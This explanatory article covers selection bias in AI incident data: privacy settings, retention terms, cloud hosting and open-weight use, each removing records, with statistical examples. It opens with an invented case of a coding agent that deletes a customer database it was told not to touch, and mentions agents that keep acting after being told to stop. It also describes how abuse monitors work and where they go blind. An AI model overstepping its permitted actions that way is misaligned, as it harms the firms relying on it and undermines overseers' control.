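# Selection bias in AI incident data when users can opt out of telemetry

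## How AI failures are recorded and what each privacy setting removes

Selection bias in AI incident data is the error that arises when recorded AI failures differ systematically from unrecorded ones. Companies that build AI models (providers) learn about failures mainly from telemetry, which consists of records of how people use a product and how it fails. The product sends these records to the provider, or the provider keeps them on its own servers. Many users and firms can deny the provider access to some or all of these records, often for good reason. A hospital owes its patients confidentiality, and many people do not want strangers to read their conversations. Later counts of failures therefore include only those that occurred in use the provider could still observe.

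An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, through misuse or through its own behaviour. Coverage is the share of all use whose records a given observer can examine. A provider may see nearly all the traffic in its own chat app, an academic a small sample of it, and a regulator only what firms send in. The observed rate is the failure rate among covered use. The true rate is the failure rate among all use, and nobody can measure it directly. The observed rate may be higher or lower than the true rate, depending on how the users who left the covered group differ from those who stayed, which is an empirical question.

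### From a deleted database to a public record

An invented case shows where records go missing. A mid-sized retailer gives a coding agent access to its systems and tells it not to touch the customer database. The agent is a program in which a language model writes and runs code with little supervision. While cleaning up after a failed update, it deletes the database anyway. Engineers restore the previous night's backup, and the firm loses a day of orders.

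*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the path from an AI failure to a public incident database as a funnel with six filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope.

Detection means that somebody is able to notice the harm. That is easy here because the retailer's website stops working and the engineers investigate. If the agent had deleted an archive that no one opens before the annual audit, the firm might have found out months later, or never. This filter depends on the person using the agent and the deploying firm, and on the provider only if its automated systems happen to check for this kind of failure.

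Attribution requires somebody to recognise the harm as an AI failure. The database server has logged a valid command under an engineer's credentials, and the log line would look the same if the engineer had typed it. The agent's transcript shows that the agent was at fault, because it contains both the instruction to leave the database alone and the command that deleted it. Without the transcript, the firm may well attribute the loss to human error.

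A record of the failure must also exist and survive. The engineer, the firm, the cloud company that hosts the model, and the provider might each hold one. Privacy arrangements affect this step most directly. If the firm uses a provider's API (the interface through which software sends requests to a model) on ordinary terms, the provider typically deletes the exchange within about 30 days, so investigators who start in the seventh week have only the firm's own logs. If the provider has agreed to store nothing, it never had a copy.

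Most such cases probably go undisclosed. The retailer's managers have no obvious reason to make the failure public and may have no duty to report it to a regulator. Mengesha and colleagues describe the existing legal duties as narrow and fragmented. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires certain providers and deployers to report serious incidents to authorities, but nobody has to publish the reports. Under-reporting is the share of incidents that someone noticed, or could have noticed, but that never reached the body collecting reports. It differs from missing coverage because the firm may know about an incident and not share it.

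If an engineer does write about the deletion on a blog, a database still has to capture the report. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, relies on contributors, who mostly send in news articles. When Mengesha and colleagues examined it, 123 named people had made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to sort clusters of news articles from a media platform. Neither will include a blog post that no journalist or contributor reads. The AI Incident Database is a form of spontaneous reporting, which depends on people sending in reports of harm. Active surveillance means looking for harm in a defined population whether or not anyone reports it, and the nearest thing to it in AI is a provider's monitoring of its own traffic.

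The last filter is scope. The AI Incident Database accepts events in which an AI system is implicated in alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment, so the database deletion would qualify even if the backup had restored every order. The OECD monitor classifies an event as an "incident" only if it led to a listed kind of harm, and as a "hazard" if it could plausibly have done so. A near miss can therefore count as an incident in the first catalogue but not in the second.

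Losses at the six filters multiply. If each filter passed half of the incidents that reached it, only one in 64 would reach the database. The real fractions are unknown and surely differ by type of harm, since public databases lean towards dramatic events that reach the news. A case study by Mengesha and colleagues gives a sense of the scale. They estimated that chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025 with US users who had sought support for it. The AI Incident Database held two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025.

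That estimate is rough because it applies ChatGPT figures to every chatbot on the market. Its most important inputs came from OpenAI, which had published the share of its weekly users whose conversations contain explicit signs of suicidal planning (0.15%) and the proportion of its models' replies that it judged undesirable. Both figures come from telemetry. If OpenAI had been unable to examine those conversations, the public would have had little more than the fourteen entries.

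### Training, storage and checking

An AI provider can promise not to train on users' data, not to keep it, or not to look at it, and it can make any one of these promises without the others. Discussions of AI privacy often treat the three as the same.

OpenAI does not train on temporary chats in ChatGPT, but according to its *Data controls in ChatGPT*, it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Business customers with a zero data retention agreement get a stronger promise on storage, but OpenAI still examines each of their requests with classifiers, which are models that sort text or images into categories such as harmful and harmless. Users can avoid training, storage and examination by the provider all at once only by running a model on private hardware, without the provider's involvement.

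Abuse monitoring is automated or human checking of use for breaches of the provider's rules, and it mainly targets misconduct by customers. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, described its system in July 2025. Classifiers score prompts and responses for harmful content. A second stage looks for patterns across a customer's use, such as frequent severe flags or repeated jailbreak attempts (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions). Another model then reviews a sample of what the first stages flag, and an employee steps in when the confidence of the automated review is too low. The retailer in the invented case has broken no rule. Its prompts are unremarkable and its agent's commands are ordinary database commands, so probably no stage would flag them. An abuse monitor can therefore cover all use and still miss almost all of a model's own mistakes.

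OpenAI writes in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that some risks may only become visible across several interactions, such as an agent that keeps acting after someone has told it to stop. The company adds that the safety systems then compatible with zero data retention assessed each interaction separately.

### Consumer opt-outs and the usage studies

A training opt-out bars the provider from training models on a user's conversations. In ChatGPT, users opt out by turning off "Improve the model for everyone", which is on by default for personal accounts. Opting out does not delete or hide saved chats. A limited number of OpenAI staff and contractors may still open the user's consumer chats to investigate abuse or a security incident, give support, or handle legal matters, but not to improve OpenAI's models.

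OpenAI may still train on an entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training, when the user clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a reply. It may also train on sessions in its Trusted Access programmes, which support more sensitive work such as cybersecurity, whatever the user's general setting. Deleting a chat does far more to remove a record than opting out of training does. OpenAI erases deleted chats within 30 days, unless it has already stripped them of identifying details or has to keep them for security or legal reasons.

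Anthropic, which provides the Claude models, has similar rules. According to its page *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic keeps chats in de-identified form for up to five years if consumers allow training. Consumers who refuse can keep or delete their chats, and Anthropic removes deleted chats from its back-end systems within 30 days. However, if its automated safety systems flag a chat as a breach of the usage policy, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. The page lists no exception for people who opted out.

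Under this rule, conversations that a classifier flagged stay on file for years, while the ones it missed disappear on the ordinary schedule as users delete them. An incident researcher who returns in 2028 with a better classifier can re-examine the flagged conversations but not all of the ones the earlier classifier missed.

So a training opt-out changes little for the provider's own safety team. Outside researchers lose much more, as OpenAI's studies of ChatGPT use show. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified what they call a "representative sample" of consumer conversations and found that non-work messages had grown from 53% to more than 70% of use. In February 2026, OpenAI turned the work into a regular public data series, Signals. OpenAI's launch report (2026) lists the exclusion of people who opted out of training, and of users with a declared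 age under 18, among its privacy protections.

The full list of exclusions is longer. According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, the February release drew on 1.8 million conversations from July 2024 to December 2025, and left out:

- users who had opted out of training
- users who gave their age as under 18
- conversations that users had deleted
- users whose accounts OpenAI had banned or who had a deactivated account
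- all messages from enterprise accounts

The October 2026 update, *Signals individual data*, also leaves out Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In it, OpenAI acknowledges that the data probably underrepresent business and technical use. OpenAI publishes a separate series on adoption by organisations.

If a ChatGPT user turns the training switch off and changes nothing else, OpenAI still stores her chats and checks them with automated systems, and an investigator may still read them if something looks like abuse. Signals excludes her chats, however, so the public data no longer cover her, although OpenAI's internal data still do.

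These limits are acceptable in Signals as a study of topics and tasks, and excluding people who declined to share their data is a respectful default, but the limits would be a problem if someone used the sample to look for incidents. Leaving out banned accounts removes many of the people who misused the product badly enough for OpenAI to notice. The sample is also small relative to the volume of use. At 100,000 messages a month, a failure that occurs once in a million messages would turn up about once in ten months. The classifiers receive each message cut to 5,000 characters, with at most the ten messages before it. That is plenty for identifying a topic but very little for following an agent through a long task.

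Because no researcher may read the messages in Signals, OpenAI compared its classifiers with human judgement on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users had agreed to share. If people who agree to share write differently from people who do not, the accuracy figures also have some selection bias.

### Business terms, zero retention and exemptions

The default is different for businesses. OpenAI has not trained on API traffic since 1 March 2023 unless the customer opts in, and the same default applies to its workplace versions of ChatGPT. Under its ordinary terms, it still keeps abuse monitoring logs of API use, which may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs, for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or the company needs them to protect its services or third parties. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* describes a similar arrangement,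 in which Anthropic deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days but keeps flagged text for two years and scores for seven. In workplace products that let people return to old conversations, the chats stay until the customer deletes them.

Under the stricter arrangement of zero data retention (ZDR), the provider agrees not to store prompts and responses after processing them, with stated exceptions. OpenAI and Anthropic decide which customers qualify, so customers cannot turn it on themselves. The exceptions determine which records remain for counting failures.

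Anthropic's is the most useful of them for this purpose. Under ZDR, Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and it may keep content where it needs to comply with the law or combat misuse or harm. It can use the classifier results to work out how often its classifiers fired for a ZDR customer. But unless it kept the content under the misuse exception, nobody can check afterwards whether a flag was right or find the cases that the classifiers missed.

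Under OpenAI's best-known exception to ZDR, the company scans image and file inputs for child sexual abuse material and keeps images that its classifier flags so that a person can review them. US law requires providers to report apparent material of this kind. As a result, this category of misuse is better recorded than almost any other among customers who otherwise leave no records.

ZDR also has gaps because some features cannot work without storing data, so a firm with a ZDR agreement may leave more data behind than it expects. OpenAI lists stored conversations, batch jobs, uploaded files and fine-tuning among the API functions that do not qualify for ZDR, and Anthropic keeps files uploaded through its file service until the customer deletes them.

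OpenAI offers a second exemption, Modified Abuse Monitoring, which excludes customer content from the abuse monitoring logs, with the same exception for flagged images, but lets the customer use every feature of the platform, including those that store data. A prompt can therefore stay on OpenAI's servers for 30 days or more because the customer's application needs it there, yet be missing from the logs that the safety team uses.

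Microsoft runs a scheme with nearly the same name. Approved customers are exempt from human review, though automated detection continues, and Microsoft warns them that this means detection of potential abuse "may be less accurate". Companies rarely acknowledge in their own documentation that a privacy arrangement makes misuse harder for them to see. Microsoft does not say how much accuracy it loses.

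Geography comes into this as well. To have OpenAI store API data at rest in any region outside the United States, a customer must first obtain approval for one of the abuse monitoring controls. For most regions, among them Japan, India, Canada and the United Kingdom, that means either ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring. A Japanese insurer that only wanted its data to stay in Japan ends up, as a condition of getting it, with less content in the abuse logs than an American competitor on default terms. Its reasons for leaving have nothing to do with how its staff behave, and yet the logs will now say less about Japanese insurers. (They will say just as little about its chatbot's errors in Japanese.)

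In return for either exemption, OpenAI makes the customer responsible for its users' conduct and any legally required reporting. This shifts detection and disclosure to the deploying firm, which has the least to gain from publicity.

Both companies have been trying to reduce this loss during 2026. Anthropic now requires 30 days of retention by default for its most capable models. OpenAI is introducing Private Safety Processing, and Anthropic is introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Both systems automatically search across a customer's traffic without OpenAI or Anthropic staff reading the content. OpenAI's system returns a safety signal, a short automated notice that a pattern of use looks dangerous, without the underlying text.

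### Models on someone else's servers

Many firms rent the provider's models from a cloud company, and the cloud company's rules then determine who holds the records.

On Amazon Bedrock, AWS's model-hosting service, data retention depends on the model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists two main cases. For OpenAI's proprietary models, AWS keeps only the traffic that its classifiers flag, for up to 30 days. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may review what the classifiers flag. AWS shares none of this stored data with the model providers. So if the retailer had run its agent on Fable 5 through Bedrock, AWS, which did not build the model and is looking for abuse, would have kept a transcript of the deletion for up to 30 days. With one of OpenAI's models, AWS would have kept the transcript only if a classifier had flagged it.

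Google Cloud's logging depends on both the customer's contract and the model. For most of Google's own models, Google may log prompts when automated classifiers detect suspicious activity, and it keeps those logs for up to 90 days. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt by default, without having to apply or give a reason. For outside models that Google designates as "Advanced AI", which include Claude Fable and OpenAI's recent GPT models, Google logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days unless the provider approves a ZDR exemption for the project.

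It is not entirely clear who sees these logs. Google requires customers of Claude Fable 5 to enable sharing with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, according to its documentation, while Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes the retained data as staying in Google's cloud. These statements could both be true if Anthropic's systems examine the logs there, but neither document confirms this. The answer affects coverage because Anthropic can count failures among Google's customers if it has access to the logs, but otherwise depends on Google to report them.

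Open-weight models are those whose trained parameters anyone may download. A firm that runs one on its own machines sends no prompts to anybody. There is no real-time check unless the firm installs one, no copy outside the firm, and no reviewer who does not work there. (Renting an open-weight model from a cloud company can come close to this. AWS exempts OpenAI's open-weight models from the retention that it applies to the proprietary ones.)

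A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the amount of use. Zero data retention (ZDR) mostly affects the failure count, because the provider gives up the content of requests but keeps usage statistics and billing information, so it still knows roughly how much use it cannot see. When people run an open-weight model on private hardware, the developer loses both numbers. It can count downloads, but these don't measure use, since one download may serve a hobbyist for an afternoon or a bank for three years.

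The table sets the arrangements side by side, on the terms in force in late 2026 except for Microsoft's, which date from July 2025.

| Arrangement | Checks in real time | What the provider or host stores | Who may read it | Research data that lose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer account with training opt-out | Yes | Saved chats until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; temporary ChatGPT chats up to 30 days. Anthropic: flagged text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 | Authorised staff and contractors, for abuse, support and legal matters | OpenAI's Signals, through the user's own choice |
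| Business or API terms without training | Yes | API content up to 30 days, flagged content longer; workplace chats until the customer deletes them | Authorised reviewers at the provider | Signals data on individual accounts |
| ZDR | Yes; OpenAI's standard checks take each interaction alone | No prompts or responses, with exceptions. Anthropic keeps classifier results; OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child abuse material | Nobody at the provider, outside the exceptions | Any study that needs the text |
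| Approved exemption from abuse monitoring | Yes | OpenAI: no content in abuse logs, though product features may store it | No human abuse reviewer, except for flagged images at OpenAI | Signals data on individual accounts; studies built on abuse logs |
| Model hosted by a cloud company | Yes | AWS: flagged or all traffic up to 30 days, for certain models. Google Cloud: flagged prompts up to 90 days, or all traffic up to 30, by model and contract | The host's staff in some cases; the provider's access varies | The model provider's own usage studies, unless the host shares data |
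| Open-weight model on private machines | Only if the operator adds them | Nothing outside the operator's own logs | The operator | Every provider's data |

These terms have changed, which complicates one of the more sensible ways of using imperfect incident data. Mengesha and colleagues recommend comparing two periods instead of trusting a single count, because a stable bias cancels out as long as the method of measurement stays fixed. That condition was not met in 2026. Anthropic's retention rule took effect on 9 June. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists the models under that rule, shows additions on 31 August and 9 November, and also offers eligible customers a temporary return to ZDR for some of them. AWS allows this on Bedrock until 31 December 2026, after which it will store all of those customers' traffic for up to 30 days and search it for abuse. If AWS detects more misuse of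 Claude in January 2027 than in December, the larger number of stored records could explain the increase without any change in how people behave.

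## When missing records distort a failure rate

Missing records bias a failure rate only if failures are more or less common in unrecorded use than in recorded use. If failures are equally common in both, a provider could lose nine in ten records and still get the rate roughly right.

Suppose a provider has a million accounts and can examine 800,000 of them. The other 200,000 are hidden from it by zero data retention, deletion or some other arrangement. An account counts as a case of misuse if its owner seriously broke the provider's rules during the month, and we assume for now that the provider catches every case among the visible accounts. If the misuse rate is 1 per 1,000 among visible accounts and 3 per 1,000 among hidden ones, there are 800 visible cases and 600 hidden ones. The true rate is therefore 1.4 per 1,000, and the observed rate of 1 per 1,000 is 29% too low.

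Suppose instead that the hidden accounts mostly belong to hospitals and insurers with strict compliance departments, and that their misuse rate is only 0.2 per 1,000. They add 40 cases, so the true rate is 0.84 per 1,000 and the observed rate is 19% too high. In both scenarios, the provider's records show the same 800,000 accounts and 800 cases.

The error is the visible rate minus the hidden rate, multiplied by the share of accounts that are hidden. With the riskier hidden accounts, that is (1 − 3) × 0.2, or −0.4 per 1,000. With the safer ones, it is (1 − 0.2) × 0.2, or +0.16 per 1,000. If hidden accounts also misuse the product at 1 per 1,000, the error is zero whatever share of accounts is hidden.

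Missing records make a raw count too low even when hidden and visible accounts behave identically and the rate is unaffected. In that case, the provider still counts 800 cases when there were 1,000. Public catalogues such as the AI Incident Database hold counts with no measure of use, so every hidden failure makes their totals too low. Low coverage also makes a rate noisier. If the true rate is 1.4 per 1,000 and the provider can examine only 10,000 accounts chosen at random, it should expect 14 cases, but anything from 8 to 21 would be unremarkable.

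### Three kinds of missing record

Statisticians classify missing data by what determines whether a record is missing. This approach goes back to 1976, when Donald Rubin modelled the probability that a record exists (*Six Statistical Senses*, 2022).

Records are missing completely at random when their absence is unrelated to failures or to anything that predicts them. An example would be a storage fault that wiped the logs of every account whose number ends in 3 or 7. The provider would lose a fifth of its cases and a fifth of its accounts, so the failure rate would not change. OpenAI's random draw of 100,000 messages a month for Signals, its public data on ChatGPT use, is harmless for the same reason. The exclusions OpenAI applies to Signals could distort a rate because they depend on what users chose or did.

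Records are "missing at random" when traits that the observer knows for every account fully explain the link between absence and failure. The name is confusing because the absence may follow a strong pattern. Records from the million accounts could be missing in this way. Suppose developers, who reach the model through the API, misuse it at a rate of 3.8 per 1,000, and people who use the chat app misuse it at 0.6 per 1,000, whether or not their accounts are visible. Developers also hide their records far more often than chat users do.

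| Account type | Visible accounts | Hidden accounts | Misuse per 1,000 | Visible cases | Hidden cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 100,000 | 150,000 | 3.8 | 380 | 570 |
| Chat | 700,000 | 50,000 | 0.6 | 420 | 30 |
| All | 800,000 | 200,000 | 1 if visible, 3 if hidden | 800 | 600 |

The provider knows from its billing records how many accounts of each type it has. If it applies the developers' visible rate to all 250,000 developer accounts and the chat users' visible rate to all 750,000 chat accounts, it gets the correct total of 1,400.

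This works only if some accounts of every type are visible. OpenAI's Signals data contain no enterprise accounts, so a researcher would have to assume that a bank's employees, for example, behave like people on personal plans.

Records are missing not at random when their absence depends on the failure itself, even among accounts that match on every known trait. Statisticians call this mechanism "non-ignorable". For example, two developers may be in the same country, on the same plan, and send the same volume of requests, but one runs a phishing operation and has hidden her records for that reason. If there are many like her, hidden developer accounts have a higher misuse rate than visible ones, and the provider's corrected total is too low. The provider cannot detect this problem without the missing records, so any correction rests partly on an assumption about the hidden accounts.

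### How large the error can be

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact expression for the error:

$$\text{observed rate} - \text{true rate} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here f is coverage, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome across all accounts, where the outcome is 1 for an account with misuse and 0 for one without. The term ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation across all accounts between being visible and having misuse. The error equals the covariance between visibility and misuse, divided by coverage. To derive the formula, Meng rewrote that covariance as ρ multiplied by the standard deviations of the two variables, and simplified. This is only algebra, so it holds for any dataset whose recorded values are correct.

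In the example with riskier hidden accounts, f is 0.8, so the square root is 0.5, and σ is about 0.037. The error is −0.0004, or −0.4 per 1,000, so ρ is about −0.021. Meng warns against dismissing a correlation this small by intuition, as most researchers would, because a rare outcome restricts how far the correlation can be from zero. Even if all 1,400 accounts with misuse were hidden, ρ would only reach −0.075.

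A more intuitive measure is the effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would typically be wrong by the same amount. For the 800,000 visible accounts it is about 8,700. In other words, the provider would do slightly better with full access to 10,000 accounts drawn at random from the whole million. (To draw that sample it would have to open accounts whose owners had refused, so this is a measure of what is missing and not a proposal.)

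A conventional margin of error does not account for this bias. From 800 cases in 800,000 accounts, an analyst would put the rate between 0.93 and 1.07 per 1,000 with 95% confidence, well below the true rate of 1.4. If the provider grew to 100 million accounts with the same proportions, the interval would shrink to between 0.993 and 1.007, but the error and the effective sample size would not change. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

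Meng's example was the 2016 US presidential election. In a large survey, the correlation between responding and supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005. At that value, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. The pattern seems to have lasted. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found that a 2024 election poll's predictions of Trump's vote share had bigger errors in states with bigger samples.

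Nobody can calculate ρ from the visible records alone, because every account in them is visible, and a correlation with visibility requires some accounts that are not. Pollsters can calculate it once the votes are counted, but AI providers have no comparable full count.

### The vaccination surveys

Researchers could similarly check surveys of COVID-19 vaccination against official uptake figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley et al., *Nature*, 2021) compared those figures with two very large surveys. One, run by Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group with Facebook, had about 250,000 responses a week. The other, the Census Bureau's Household Pulse, had about 75,000. By May 2021, the Facebook survey overestimated uptake among adults by 17 percentage points and the Census survey by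 14. The Facebook survey was no better for estimating national uptake than a random sample of ten people.

*Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021), the survey designers' reply to an earlier draft, disputes the lesson drawn from the overestimate but not the overestimate itself. The designers had built the survey to detect changes and local outbreaks, which a biased survey can do if its bias stays fairly constant. They also calculated that, to rank the 50 states by vaccination rate as accurately as their survey did, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people on one of the survey's worst days, and more than 70,000 early in the campaign, when the states' rates were nearly equal and so hard to rank. An effective sample size therefore applies to only one question, and a dataset that is hopeless for estimating a national rate may be decent for ranking states.

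I would give less weight to their evidence on trends.

Within each state, the survey's estimates rose over time largely as the CDC's did, but the share of people who have had a first dose can only go up, so almost any survey would capture much of that trend. Bradley and colleagues found that both large surveys exaggerated how fast uptake was rising, so the bias was growing. The smaller survey was also more accurate in a later comparison in India. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that the international version of the Facebook survey had a median of 25,000 responses and an average error of 37%, against 2,700 responses and 14% for a rival.

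Reinhart and Tibshirani also point out that ρ can change even when nobody's willingness to respond has changed, because it also depends on how common the outcome is. If misuse became ten times as common in both visible and hidden accounts, ρ would go from −0.021 to −0.068, yet the observed rate would still be 29% too low. An analyst therefore can't measure ρ for spam and reuse it for something much rarer, such as attempts to build a weapon.

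Meng's expression also leaves out measurement error. The example assumes that the provider's classifier catches every visible case and flags no innocent accounts, which no real classifier does. If it also flagged one innocent account in every 1,000, it would report about 1,600 cases among the visible accounts, or 2 per 1,000. The observed rate would then be 43% too high, even though omitting the riskier hidden accounts lowers it. When failures are this rare, a small rate of false alarms can outweigh the effect of selection.

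### Why hidden records and misuse might go together

A correlation between hiding records and misusing a model can arise in several ways, and they call for different responses.

The same factor may affect both whether users opt out and whether they misuse a model. Technically skilled people might be more likely to find the privacy settings and better able to misuse a model, which would make the observed rate too low. A strict compliance department might insist on zero data retention (ZDR) and also discourage employees from misusing the model, which would make the observed rate too high. The net direction of the bias depends on who opts out. If the provider knows the shared factor, such as whether a customer is a hospital, it can remove that part of the bias by comparing customers of the same type.

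Some people may opt out to hide what they are doing. This always pushes the observed rate down, and the provider can't adjust for it in the same way because it has no record of anyone's motives.

This possibility mattered in a copyright case against OpenAI, in which news publishers wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence. In May 2025, US Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to delete (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, 2025). According to a second order three days later, *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), OpenAI objected that it was already preserving tens of billions of conversations, so the small number it had destroyed could not materially help the publishers. This argument is statistically sound only if the deleted chats resemble the preserved ones.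 If people who infringe copyright delete chats more often, the preserved chats understate infringement, however many there are.

In June, Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) quotes him as calling it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete data because they may be infringing copyrights. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, rejected as unsupported and false the idea that people who delete their data are probably hiding infringement.

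Stein and EFF could both be right. In the million-account example, the misuse rate is three times as high among hidden accounts as among visible ones, yet 997 out of every 1,000 hidden accounts involve no misuse. Deleting a chat or opting out is therefore very poor evidence against any one person, but the small minority who hide misuse can still make the measured rate 29% too low.

In an order filed on 9 October 2025, Wang freed OpenAI from the general duty to preserve new logs, but the logs it had already saved stayed accessible (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*). In principle, someone with lawful access could use those logs to test whether deleted chats differ from kept ones, although the people who deleted the chats never agreed to that use.

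Finally, an incident may lead to the loss of its own record. A user who gets a disturbing reply may delete the conversation. A provider that bans an account for fraud may remove the account's records. A retailer whose coding agent has wiped a database may negotiate zero data retention (ZDR), and the provider's ordinary logs of the event expire within 30 days.

OpenAI's exclusions from Signals, which cover training opt-outs, deleted chats and banned accounts, could distort a failure rate through all of these routes. Removing banned accounts would have the perverse effect of lowering the observed misuse rate more as enforcement improved. If the provider in the example banned half of the 800 visible accounts with misuse and then dropped them from its data, the observed rate would fall to 0.5 per 1,000.

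An incident can also make a record last longer. Anthropic, for example, keeps flagged chats after users delete them. If users delete half of their chats within a year, the flagged share of the remaining chats will roughly double. A provider can avoid most of these problems by counting each incident when it happens and keeping the count after the record is deleted.

### Patterns that exist only among recorded cases

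Selection can also make two unrelated things look related. Imagine 1,000 AI incidents, of which half caused severe harm and half involved a famous company, with no connection between the two. A database that records every incident that was severe or involved a famous company would include 750 of them and miss the 250 that were neither. Of the recorded incidents, 50% of those at famous companies were severe, compared with all of those at obscure companies, because an incident at an obscure company had to be severe to be recorded. A reader of the database would conclude that AI from obscure companies is twice as dangerous. Statisticians call this collider bias because two separate causes, here severity and fame, meet in one effect, being recorded.

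Something similar may explain a striking pattern in Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They collected 487 public records of failures and security flaws involving AI agents. In 336 of these, a generative AI system itself took the action, and the share with actual harm rose steeply with autonomy:

- 8% for assistants
- 8% for copilots that need a person's approval
- 24% for semi-autonomous systems
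- 54% for fully autonomous systems

Records entered the registry by very different paths. Of all 487, 285 came from researchers' demonstrations and flaws reported through responsible disclosure, and only 5 of those involved actual harm. The other 202 came from attacks and failures observed in real use, and 179 of those involved actual harm. Among the 336, the copilots had just two records from real use and the fully autonomous systems had 33. The rise could therefore come largely from which systems security researchers choose to probe, rather than from autonomy itself. Greater autonomy may well cause more harm, but Kumar and colleagues say their data cannot show this.

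The overall share of harmful cases is also sensitive to which sources are included. One website was the first source for 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved actual harm. Excluding them raises the share from 24% to 31%.

### Trends, comparisons and the mix of incidents

An observed rate can be wrong and still show the correct proportional change. If misuse doubled in both visible and hidden accounts and nobody changed their telemetry settings, the observed rate would rise from 1 to 2 per 1,000 and the true rate from 1.4 to 2.8.

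The trend in visible misuse becomes misleading when users switch to ZDR. Suppose 100,000 visible accounts switch, including 300 of the 800 with misuse, and nobody behaves differently. The provider now sees 500 cases in 700,000 accounts, or 0.71 per 1,000. The visible rate has fallen by 29%, but the true rate is still 1.4 per 1,000. If only 200 of the accounts that switched had misuse, the rate would have fallen among both visible accounts (to 0.86 per 1,000) and hidden ones (from 3 to 2.67), because the accounts that switched would have had a higher misuse rate than the visible group and a lower one than the hidden group. The provider could then truthfully report that the misuse rate had fallen in both groups, although the total number of cases had not changed.

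The provider can partly check for this by following only the accounts that stayed visible throughout. In the example, those 700,000 accounts had 500 cases before the move and 500 after, so the apparent improvement disappears. The check does not show what happens among the accounts that left.

Changes in what gets reported and recorded also affect trends in public databases. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which builds an index of AI incidents for insurers, notes that public attention to AI brings in more reports as use grows, while individual incidents get less coverage as AI becomes routine. According to the paper, under-reporting is probably much the larger effect. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, the yearly share of records with actual harm changes with the mix of field incidents and research demonstrations, so it cannot be used to track risk over time.

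Comparisons between providers can mislead even when each provider measures its visible accounts perfectly. Suppose two companies have the same true rate of 1.4 per 1,000. The first can't examine the 200,000 riskier accounts from the example, so it reports a rate of 1 per 1,000. The second sells only to consumers, can examine every account, and reports 1.4. A regulator who ranked them on these figures would penalise the second company, even though its true rate is the same and its records are more complete.

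Published totals of banned accounts have a related flaw because they partly reflect how much a company invests in trust and safety tools, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* observes. A company that improves its detection may therefore appear to have a worse problem. Press-based databases are skewed towards companies that journalists already follow. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which matched AI incidents to companies' filings with the US securities regulator, warns that such databases overrepresent large, English-speaking firms.

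Hidden records can also change the apparent mix of incidents. Suppose 480 of the 800 visible cases are spam and 320 are fraud, while 120 of the 600 hidden cases are spam and 480 are fraud. Fraud then makes up 40% of the cases the provider sees but 57% of all cases. A provider that assigned investigators by the visible mix would put too few of them on fraud.

Some harms are scarce in the data for reasons that have little to do with privacy settings. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, drew on three public repositories skewed toward acute and alarming events. It lists growing dependence on a chatbot and subtle persuasion among the harms that are probably under-counted, because they rarely produce a single reportable event. A provider that had all of a child's chats would still miss these harms if it checked each conversation separately.

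## Who opts out, and how they differ from those who do not

People decline to share data for many reasons, only some of which are related to how they behave. There is little direct evidence about AI users, but economists and medical researchers have measured who withholds data in other settings, sometimes with access to the records of people who refused.

### How the question changes who agrees

Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2023), in *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, asked 5,028 American Facebook users how much money they would want for sharing five kinds of data with researchers and advertisers: their profile page, posts, likes, friends list and answers to a survey. Participants said yes or no to each price on a list, then typed an exact figure. A computer had already drawn a price at random. If a lottery picked the participant and the computer's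 price was at least as high as the typed figure, the participant handed over the data and received the computer's price. This gave participants a reason to answer honestly, because they could lose a deal they wanted by asking for too much or be committed to one they didn't want by asking for too little.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the question with "yes" already selected (an opt-out default), with "no" already selected (opt-in), or to choose for themselves. They also varied whether the listed prices ran from $0 to $50 or from $50 to $100. In the version published in *Marketing Science* in 2025, the opt-out default lowered the amount people wanted by 22% compared with opt-in, and the lower-priced list lowered it by 37%. But the lower-priced list also raised the share of answers refusing to sell at any price from 15.5% to 21.2%.

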